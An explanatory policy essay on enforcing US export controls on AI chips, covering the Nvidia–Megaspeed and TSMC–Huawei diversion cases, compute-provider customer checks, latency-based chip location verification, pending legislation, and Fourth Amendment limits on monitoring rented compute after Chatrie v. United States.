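Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. At the Senate hearing, Huang defended the statement, saying Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he had known since 2024 of a government inquiry into Megaspeed but could not recall when he learned of the sales ban. Senators pressed him on this because he had been in a relationship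 with Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the spying allegations, and Jensen Huang denied sharing sensitive company information with her.

Nvidia could not know that no chips had left a data center it had been unable to check, so "we don't know" would have been a more accurate answer than "no diversion." The ban does not strictly contradict Nvidia's statement, since a customer's refusal to allow an inspection is a good reason to stop selling to it but does not prove diversion.

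Nvidia says it complied with export law. On the day of the testimony, a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. But the department had never formally investigated Huang, according to the Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), a Reuters report from a week earlier. Department officials relied on investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and Supermicro, and their conclusion could change as those continue. Nvidia has received subpoenas, though WKYU's source says investigators do not see it as a target.

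Whether Nvidia looked closely enough is a harder question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether the company knew its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard Nvidia's general counsel testify in private and concluded that the company probably had the controls of a video game chip company. Controls that weak would be enough for blame by Thompson's standard, but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation.

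### The TSMC dies

Huawei obtained chips through a gap much earlier in the supply chain. Since 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC informed the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.

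Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. BIS had put Sophgo on the Entity List that January. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Unlike Nvidia, TSMC was looking at the product itself. A fab has the full design of each chip it makes and can tell a large AI processor from a simpler part, but TSMC could not see where its customer would send the finished dies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which added checks for fabs and packaging companies.

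The November 2026 rule tightened controls on chip transfers by requiring fabs and packagers to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer counts as "approved" or "authorized." This spares TSMC from guessing which customers are honest, but it also burdens honest ones. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

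### How much BIS can check

BIS has to police all of this with a small budget. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, to cover licensing and enforcement for every product it controls. The contracts that Reuters found at Megaspeed were worth more than 50 times the 2026 budget. BIS had roughly 600 staff in 2024. In fiscal 2023 it carried out about 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. These checks also cover every kind of controlled product, and they require the host country's cooperation. CNA describes the June 2025 check on Megaspeed as voluntary.

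The Commerce and Justice Departments give a more favorable picture. In a joint statement in November 2026, they counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor cases under the Trump administration and an 18-fold rise in monetary penalties for export violations compared with the previous administration, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*. A few large settlements could account for most of that rise. Because the figures measure punishment, it is hard to tell from them how much smuggling BIS detects.

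Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* uses 140,000 for the same year, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Even tens of thousands would be a large failure for a system whose main sanction depends on catching violators.

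The Entity List is easier to use than prosecution, but before November 2026 BIS had added no one to it for more than a year. The Megaspeed listing then led to a dispute over its scope. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacked the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods, which matters because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejected this reading and said that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

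### Know-your-customer rules and remote access

If BIS can't inspect every buyer, it can require companies to do more checking. Sellers already ask who will use the hardware, but they often rely on the buyer's word. In July 2026, Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three companies in the Aperia group. According to *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026), the charges allege that Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of their products.

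Compute providers are in a better position than sellers because their relationship with the customer continues. A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the account uses and for how long. It can ask for ownership records and notice when a small company's usage suddenly grows. But it normally does not see the customer's data or code, and heavy use looks much the same whether the customer is training a model or running one for millions of people. If the customer resells the capacity, the provider may not know who is behind it. It also cannot see what the same customer rents from a competitor.

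At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia chips to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that these users were "not my customers" and that knowing end users was a real problem for Nvidia. The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, makes that answer harder to defend. Its license requirement for data centers applies once a supplier knows that a center gives, or will give, companies from China and other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

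For calculations with 16-bit numbers, that threshold equals 12 million ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion operations per second. A customer using that capacity at full speed would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 154 days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of a chip's top speed, so the same work would take about a year. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a useful amount of compute without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

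Under the rule, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data center checks its customers, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control them. If the data center will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, advising clients that BIS will presume they know of a prohibited use. On either reading, a supplier can no longer defend itself by saying that the data center withheld information.

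The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold, it needs permission for chips it already owns, and the supplier must have warned it of this. Access through an intermediary counts too. The Vanguard USA notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A provider would have to know what its customer is computing to apply this exemption, but most providers can't see that.

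All this still depends on sending or transferring hardware. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS may control, so the agency could regulate the rental itself. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not. The Act would remove most of the doubt about whether BIS had the authority to write its November rule, but it would not give providers any more information about their customers.

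### How signal travel time shows where a chip is

Location verification is a technical check of roughly where a chip is after it has been sold. A designer or regulator could use it to find out that a chip has moved, without relying on anyone's word. In the leading method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows which chip replied. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

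Internet signals travel at no more than about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometers per second. At that speed a signal needs about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States, a figure that an engineer gives in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Since the signal has to go out and come back, the greatest possible distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed:

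maximum distance = (speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 5 milliseconds. At a signal speed of 200,000 kilometers per second, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away (200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2). That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A cautious regulator could assume that the signal traveled at the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to 750 kilometers and still rule out Shanghai.

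Network equipment and indirect cable routes add delay, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved. A fast reply still proves that it is near. Deliberately slowing the replies would only enlarge the area where the chip might be, possibly to the entire globe, and AI Frontiers notes that this would look suspicious.

Using several landmark servers can narrow the area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Achieving that accuracy with only one landmark would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the servers have to be close to the data centers. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

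Location verification would cost little for an industry of this size. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites an estimate from the same institute of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting existing cloud servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 did, would explain some of the difference.

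Location verification works only if the chip is online, its key remains secret and the messages are protected against forgery. Even with better engineering, it would locate the chip and not the user. A company in Shanghai could use a chip in Malaysia remotely, and the chip would pass every check. A government worried about both where chips are and who uses them therefore needs know-your-customer rules as well as location verification.

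### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Companies would have to notify the authorities if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centers without an internet connection could comply in other ways, such as on-site audits or certification by a company headquartered in the US that keeps control of the chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

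Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors," "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips, and critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device with a built-in way for the American government to read encrypted messages. The Action Fund replies that the bill may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's function, and that a location check reveals nothing about what the chip computes. This answers the objection well for the bill's current text. Switching off chips that leave an approved area, known as geofencing, would be much more dangerous because attackers might gain control of the switch.

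Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, also asked for a full technical review before any mandate. Some critics point out that major chip redesigns take two or three years. Supporters answer that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key and that only the software has to change, which the institute thinks could take as little as six months. Nvidia's conduct has since weakened the objection. Huang told senators that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help detect smuggling, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

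The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. If foreign buyers distrust chips that report their location, they may turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, and Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept Nvidia's system. Industry executives said in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals. Supporters argue that tracking would help exports, since a government that can't tell where chips go will restrict whole countries. In its November 2026 rule, BIS imposed license requirements on five countries because it saw a higher risk of diversion there, which gives the supporters' argument some support. No one has good evidence yet on how many buyers would leave.

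To answer fears of surveillance, the Action Fund stresses that companies would hold the location data and contact the government only when they had something to report. (Whether officials would need a warrant to demand more is a separate legal question.) But it also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If he is right, it is odd to let them decide which evidence is credible enough to report. The bill would be stronger if an outside auditor could compare the location data with the companies' reports, without the government holding the data itself.

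### Rewards for informants

Employees often know what their company's paperwork hides. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that an anonymous tip led Singapore to raid 22 locations in February 2025. Prosecutors then charged three men with fraud over Dell and Supermicro servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The minister responsible could not say whether the servers stayed there, because Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders."

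The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and the House has yet to take up, would pay for such tips. Under the terms reported in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days to open a secure channel for reports and would have to investigate credible ones within 60 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass workers who lawfully reported violations.

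Whistleblower rewards suit the problem of many hands because one warehouse manager may be able to connect two companies that each deny knowing about the other. The rewards come from fines the government collects, so they work less well against a shell company that has closed its bank account and will pay none. An employee in Malaysia or Singapore may also doubt that an American law can protect a job there. The bill would probably bring in the best information about large companies with American assets, which are already the easiest to hold accountable.

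### The precedent of conflict minerals

The United States has tried before to make companies trace goods through a long supply chain. In 2010 Congress told companies listed on American stock exchanges to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups profited from mining. A rule adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2012 requires each company to make a reasonable inquiry into the minerals' origin. If the company has reason to think they came from the region, it must investigate further and publish a report.

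The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in 2015 that most companies reporting under the SEC's conflict minerals rule could not determine where their minerals came from. In 2024, the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked it to a spread of violence around small gold mines. Enforcement was also weak. A federal appeals court struck down part of the required disclosure on free speech grounds, and in 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the rule's further investigation into the source of their minerals.

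The rule got many manufacturers to question their suppliers, and industry auditors concentrated on smelters because there are only a few hundred of them. But smelting mixes ore from many mines, and afterward nobody can tell from the metal where it came from. An AI chip, however, is worth tens of thousands of dollars and has a serial number and a secret key, so its manufacturer can recognize it years later in another country.

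Chips are therefore much easier to trace than minerals, if someone can compel each company to show its records. Bloomberg could trace no further when Gigabyte refused to name a buyer. BIS can demand sales records from companies that handle chips under its rules, and a server maker that refused could lose its supply of American technology.

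## When monitoring compute requires a warrant

Whether an agency needs a warrant to monitor compute depends on what it wants to see, who holds the information and which country it is in. BIS can demand sales records from a server maker without asking a judge. It would have more difficulty getting the files a customer keeps on rented chips, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and protects companies as well as people.

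### What a warrant adds

A warrant is a judge's permission to search. Justice Elena Kagan restated the requirements for getting one in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone records. Officers must persuade a magistrate who has no part in the investigation that there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the place they want to search contains evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the place and the things they are looking for, so that permission to search one customer's account does not extend to everyone else's.

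A judge reviews a warrant request before the search because officials cannot undo reading a customer's files. Agencies have other ways to get information, most of which do not involve a judge at the start.

| Power | Who approves it beforehand | What the agency must show | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | An independent judge | Probable cause, and a particular description of the search | Usually comply first and challenge the search later |
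| Subpoena | Usually the agency or prosecutor that issues it | That the records are relevant to a lawful inquiry and the demand is not too broad | Refuse, so that the agency has to ask a court to enforce it |
| License condition | The agency that grants the license | That the law allows the condition | Turn down the license or challenge the condition |
| Administrative inspection | A judge in most industries, nobody in a few | That it chose the business under a neutral plan, or that a statute limits the inspectors | Insist on a warrant in most industries |

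Export enforcement relies heavily on subpoenas and license conditions. Exporters must keep records of controlled sales for five years, and BIS can subpoena a company that will not produce them.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) examines agency demands for more than sales records. Its example is a rule BIS proposed in January 2024, which would have required American compute providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Providers would have had to give the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. BIS did not explain how a provider would know what a model could do. Lu argues that if the provider had to look through the customer's files to find out, the reporting duty could amount to an unconstitutional search.

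### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a provider's staff searched a customer's files for the company's own reasons and then called the police, the customer would have no constitutional claim, and officers could look at whatever the staff had already seen without a warrant. But if a company searches mainly to help the government, it becomes the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment applies to its search.

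Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. Some ask whether the government knew of and allowed the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion, or cooperated with officials, any one of which is enough.

Most of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. American providers must report these images if they find them but don't have to look for them. In 2020 an appeals court decided that Google had not acted for the government when it compared customers' files with digital fingerprints of known images, because no law required the comparison. Courts have also accepted thin evidence of a private motive, such as Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

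On this reasoning, a compute provider that has to report what it already knows still counts as a private company. Lu thinks this applies to BIS's 2024 proposal, since it did not require providers to scan anything. A provider required to search for information would be in a different position. The large providers monitor how heavily customers use their machines, but there is no public sign that they examine the models customers train. If a provider began examining models just as a new law required it, it could point to its acceptable use policy, which bans illegal activity, but would struggle to show that it had made the decision independently.

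Two appeals courts have held that officers need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee opened, and two have held that they don't. A compute provider whose software flags suspicious training runs would face the same split. To be sure that officers could open a customer's files without a warrant, the provider would need an employee to open them first, which gives it a reason to be more intrusive.

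### Encrypted data, usage records and terms of service

A search occurs when officials physically intrude on protected property to get information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The difficult cases for compute involve expectations of privacy, because an agency that asks Amazon for a file does not touch the customer's property.

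Lu bases the customer's expectation of privacy largely on encryption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt files with keys only the customer holds. The companies also sell confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the provider even while a chip is processing it. Courts have long protected the contents of a locked briefcase, and a few lower courts have treated encrypted files the same way.

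The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment had never protected. If the police lawfully hold a letter in an obscure language, he argued, its author cannot object when they find a translator. Lu agrees with later commentators that a translator can learn a language but nobody can guess a modern encryption key, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does.

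This disagreement matters less for cloud storage than it may seem. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, written for the *Chatrie* case, Kerr (2026) accepts that people who store files with an internet company ordinarily keep their rights in the contents, as they would in a rented storage locker. On this view, protection comes from the customer's control over the space, whether or not the files are encrypted. That seems a sounder basis than Lu's, because a company should not lose a constitutional right by forgetting to change a setting. Encryption would still matter when the government already has a lawful copy of a file and wants to read it.

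The main obstacle for customers is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979. Lu expects courts to apply it to records of how much compute a customer bought and used, because the provider needs those records to run its business. Training data and models are more like the content of a phone call, which the doctrine does not cover.

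Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan by accepting terms that let the company examine private folders. In 2010 an appeals court had held that customers of an email company kept their expectation of privacy even though the company had the right to look at their messages. A New York court distinguished terms that mentioned law enforcement in passing from terms that told users plainly that the company would help the police.

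Lu doubts that customers consent to police monitoring by accepting the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because those terms say that customers control their own data and don't say that the company will monitor content for the police. Providers could rewrite their terms, and the November 2026 export rule gives some of them a reason to, because it requires suppliers to ask how foreign data centers check their customers. But a customer's agreement to the new terms would mean little if every large provider adopted them and left no alternative.

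### Chatrie v. United States

The Supreme Court took up the third-party doctrine again a few months after Lu's article appeared. The case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a cell phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its records for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery.

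Google had those records from an optional service called Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. Google first gave the police data on 19 users without their names. The officers asked for more data on all 19 and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. Google then supplied two hours of movements for those nine and, finally, the names of three users. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

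On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Kagan, writing for five justices, relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 decision that protected a week of records showing which cell towers a phone had used. Location History is more precise than those records, and users consult it like a diary. Kagan compared it to emails, documents and photographs that people reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them.

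The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the quality or quantity of the information. The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. The majority rejected this argument too, because almost everything people do on a phone requires them to switch something on, and they do not give up their privacy by using a phone in the ordinary way.

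Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on property grounds. He reasoned that the records were Chatrie's "effects," a Fourth Amendment term he reads as covering most personal property, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought Chatrie had taken the risk that Google would pass on the information he gave it.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the later steps unconstitutional because officers chose whom to investigate further without returning to a magistrate. Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, since courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant. The majority also left room for warrantless searches in emergencies.

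### What Chatrie changes for compute

*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's conclusion about customers' files and makes that conclusion depend less on encryption. A company that uploads training data to a rented server can claim the data as its own as strongly as a person can claim a photograph. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief supporting neither side, concludes that the opinion lays the groundwork for protecting a broad range of material in the cloud. Gorsuch's approach could also protect model weights, which a customer can usually copy, change, delete and keep from others.

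An agency would gain little by asking for only a small sample of a customer's training data, because the amount of data does not determine whether there has been a search. The decision also weakens the argument that customers give up their privacy by accepting terms of service. Alito pointed out that Google had told users it might share their location with the police, but this did not persuade the majority.

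However, companies may not be treated the same as individuals. Kagan's reasons concern people who carry phones into homes, clinics and churches. A startup's account with a compute provider may be commercially sensitive without revealing anything so intimate, and renting thousands of chips is not part of ordinary life. The Supreme Court has said since 1950 that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

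The law on machine-generated records is even less settled. A provider's logs may show how many chips an account used, how much power they drew and how they exchanged data. The bank-records decision is still law, which favors the government. Alito asked in dissent how the majority would distinguish a person's location data from an Amazon purchase history. Fallon, a lawyer writing about the geofence decision, mentions a 2025 Pennsylvania ruling that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. By contrast, NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the University of North Carolina, finds that the geofence decision casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information.

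The Fourth Amendment probably still doesn't cover a monthly total of compute use kept for billing. It is harder to predict how courts would treat minute-by-minute logs, because patterns in them can reveal what the customer is doing. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable. Because a data center is not a home, a customer would have to persuade a court to extend that reasoning to rented machines.

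An agency might also start without a suspect, as the police did in Virginia, and ask a provider for every account that used more than 10,000 chips in March. It would need no warrant if usage totals have no constitutional protection. If they have some, the agency would face the question the Court left open of how a warrant can be particular when officers do not yet know whom they are looking for. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar search of AI records in 2025, when federal investigators obtained a warrant for OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from a prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character.

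### Forcing providers to decrypt

A provider that cannot read its customers' files cannot report what is in them, so a government might order it to build a way to read them. Lu argues that such an order would probably violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them.

Ordinary reporting requirements raise few legal problems. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, the government may require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if doing so is not unduly burdensome. Customer names and chip-hours should qualify. A provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could help attackers might not, because the provider would be judging on limited evidence and may be unable to inspect the model.

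Lu treats decryption software differently because courts have recognized computer code as speech since the 1990s, in cases brought by academics who wanted to publish encryption programs. The large providers also promise their customers privacy, so an order to build a backdoor would force them to contradict themselves. If a court accepted this argument, the government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that it could, because a backdoor would expose every customer's data to catch a few, who could evade it by adding their own encryption or splitting a large training run into smaller jobs.

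This is the weakest part of Lu's analysis. The academics wanted to explain ideas to other programmers, but a decryption tool inside a data center is not used to communicate ideas to anyone. For this reason, several commentators think the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Lu replies that a provider's code also expresses its public position on privacy. But many companies advertise the safety of their products, and a safety rule does not become compelled speech because a company has advertised a different design.

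The courts have not settled the question. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone that a gunman had used, and Apple raised the free speech argument. The FBI then got into the phone another way, and the case ended without a ruling on that argument.

### Inspecting a data center

An agency might prefer to send an inspector to count the chips. The rule for such visits comes largely from *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), in which the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it made the warrant easier to get than one in a criminal case. The agency does not need to suspect the business of anything. It can instead show a judge that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. An agency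 could similarly choose data centers by the number of controlled chips they hold.

Some businesses have less protection against warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court allowed the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners know to expect inspections. Even in such industries, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections must be necessary, and the statute must limit when inspectors come and what they may examine.

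In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to add hotels to the closely regulated industries, of which it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names and show the register to any police officer who asked. The Court struck down the requirement to show the register because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested before a neutral decision-maker had considered the objection.

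Supporters of making large data centers the fifth industry open to warrantless inspection could compare them to gun dealers, who are already subject to it because weapons can do great harm and are easy to move. AI chips are small and valuable, smugglers want them, and an owner who had warning could move them or falsify paperwork. Companies that buy controlled chips also know that the government regulates them heavily.

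But in the United States these controls mostly concern exports. A data center in Virginia needs building permits and must follow environmental and labor rules, but it doesn't need a federal license to operate. Los Angeles relied on similarly general rules about hotel licenses, taxes and sanitation in *Patel*, and the Court found them insufficient. Most data centers also do much work unrelated to dangerous AI. For now, the case against allowing inspections without a warrant is stronger. A detailed licensing law for the largest AI data centers would improve the government's position, though the Court warned in *Patel* that a narrow exception could swallow the rule.

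*Patel* also matters for know-your-customer rules, because a compute provider's customer list closely resembles a hotel register. An agency could require providers to keep such a list and could subpoena it, but a provider should have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. Even a lawful inspection of the building would not entitle the agency to search customers' data, just as an inspector who may enter a storage company's building may not open the renters' lockers.

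Officials do not need a warrant to look at a data center from above. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency did not conduct a search when it photographed a chemical plant from an airplane. The Court would probably treat ordinary satellite pictures of a data center the same way.

### Location checks on sold chips

Chip location checks raise a different problem, because the government would be learning about an object someone has bought. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents attached a GPS device to a suspect's car without a valid warrant and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on the physical intrusion on the car. One of those five, along with the other four, thought that such long tracking violated the driver's expectation of privacy.

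The closest comparison to *Jones* is a tracker that agents hide in a shipment. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that this requires a warrant or the company's consent. That is a fair reading if the company owns the shipment when agents plant the device, but a later buyer has a weaker claim. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a can of chemicals with the seller's consent. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the buyer's rights, and that a search began only when agents used the beeper to learn what was inside a private home.

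A location check that the designer builds into a chip before selling it is probably not a search in most cases. It looks more like *Karo* than *Jones* because nobody intrudes on the buyer's property. The buyer also knows about the feature. The privacy argument is weak too. Phone records deserve protection because a phone goes where its owner goes, but a chip in a data center stays in one rack for years. The check would also locate the chip only to within about 80 kilometers, compared with 20 meters for Location History.

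The answer is less certain for chips that people already own. If the government made Nvidia install tracking software on them through an update, an owner could argue that this was like attaching a tracking device to a car. Nvidia would also look much more like a government agent than Google did in the child abuse cases, because the law would require it to check as well as report. BIS could avoid some of these problems by making location checks a condition of new export licenses. A company that accepts an explicit condition with legal advice has consented more clearly than a customer who scrolls past terms of service.

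The Constitution gives owners abroad little protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, because he had no voluntary connection to the United States. A court would probably reach the same conclusion about a Malaysian company that owns a data center in Malaysia. The company would have to rely on Malaysian law, its contract with the supplier and the terms of the export license. Most of the chips that American officials want to locate are abroad, so the people most subject to these checks have the weakest constitutional grounds for challenging them.

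A foreign customer who rents chips in Virginia has stronger legal protection, though the constitutional question remains open. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that American communications privacy law protects foreigners' emails on American servers.

### Three requests to one provider

Suppose federal agents suspect that a startup renting chips in Virginia is breaking export law on behalf of a foreign military. They ask the startup's compute provider for its total chip-hours in April, the identities of the people behind its account, and its model weights and training data.

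The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds to the constitutional rules by limiting what communications and cloud companies may give the government. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act requires the government to get anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the information.

| Request | What agents learn | Process they probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Name, address and source of payment | Subpoena |
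| Total chip-hours | The scale of the work, but not its purpose | Court order on less than probable cause, or possibly a subpoena |
| Model weights and training data | What the startup is building, and from what | Warrant |

Under the Stored Communications Act, government agents can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details, and session times and lengths. The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't require a warrant for these records, since they resemble the bank records that the Supreme Court held unprotected in United States v. Miller (1976). If the account is in a shell company's name, the agents may learn only who registered the company.

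Chip-hours do not appear on that list by name. Unless a court counted them as session lengths, the agents would need an order from a judge, who must find specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. From the total, the agents could estimate how much computation the startup did. If it used 2,000 H200 chips for all 30 days of April, it used 1.44 million chip-hours. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 percent of full speed the startup performed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The agents still would not know whether the startup was training a weapons model or designing drugs.

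An agency that wanted such totals from every provider each month could not rely on orders about individual customers. Congress would probably have to authorize the reports, because the Act generally bars providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. A figure for a whole data center, with no customer identified, would raise far fewer difficulties.

The agents should get a warrant for the weights and training data. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that the Act already requires one for chatbot prompts and answers, and finds signs that federal investigators agree. The Act fits rented compute at least as well, since it covers both what customers send to a company for processing and what the processing creates. The Act's text allows a subpoena for some of this content if the customer gets notice, but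 Pfefferkorn notes that technology companies now normally insist on a warrant. They have a stronger reason to do so after *Chatrie*.

The warrant should name the account, the model and the dates. It might still produce nothing readable if the startup holds the only encryption key, because the provider can hand over the files but can't open them.

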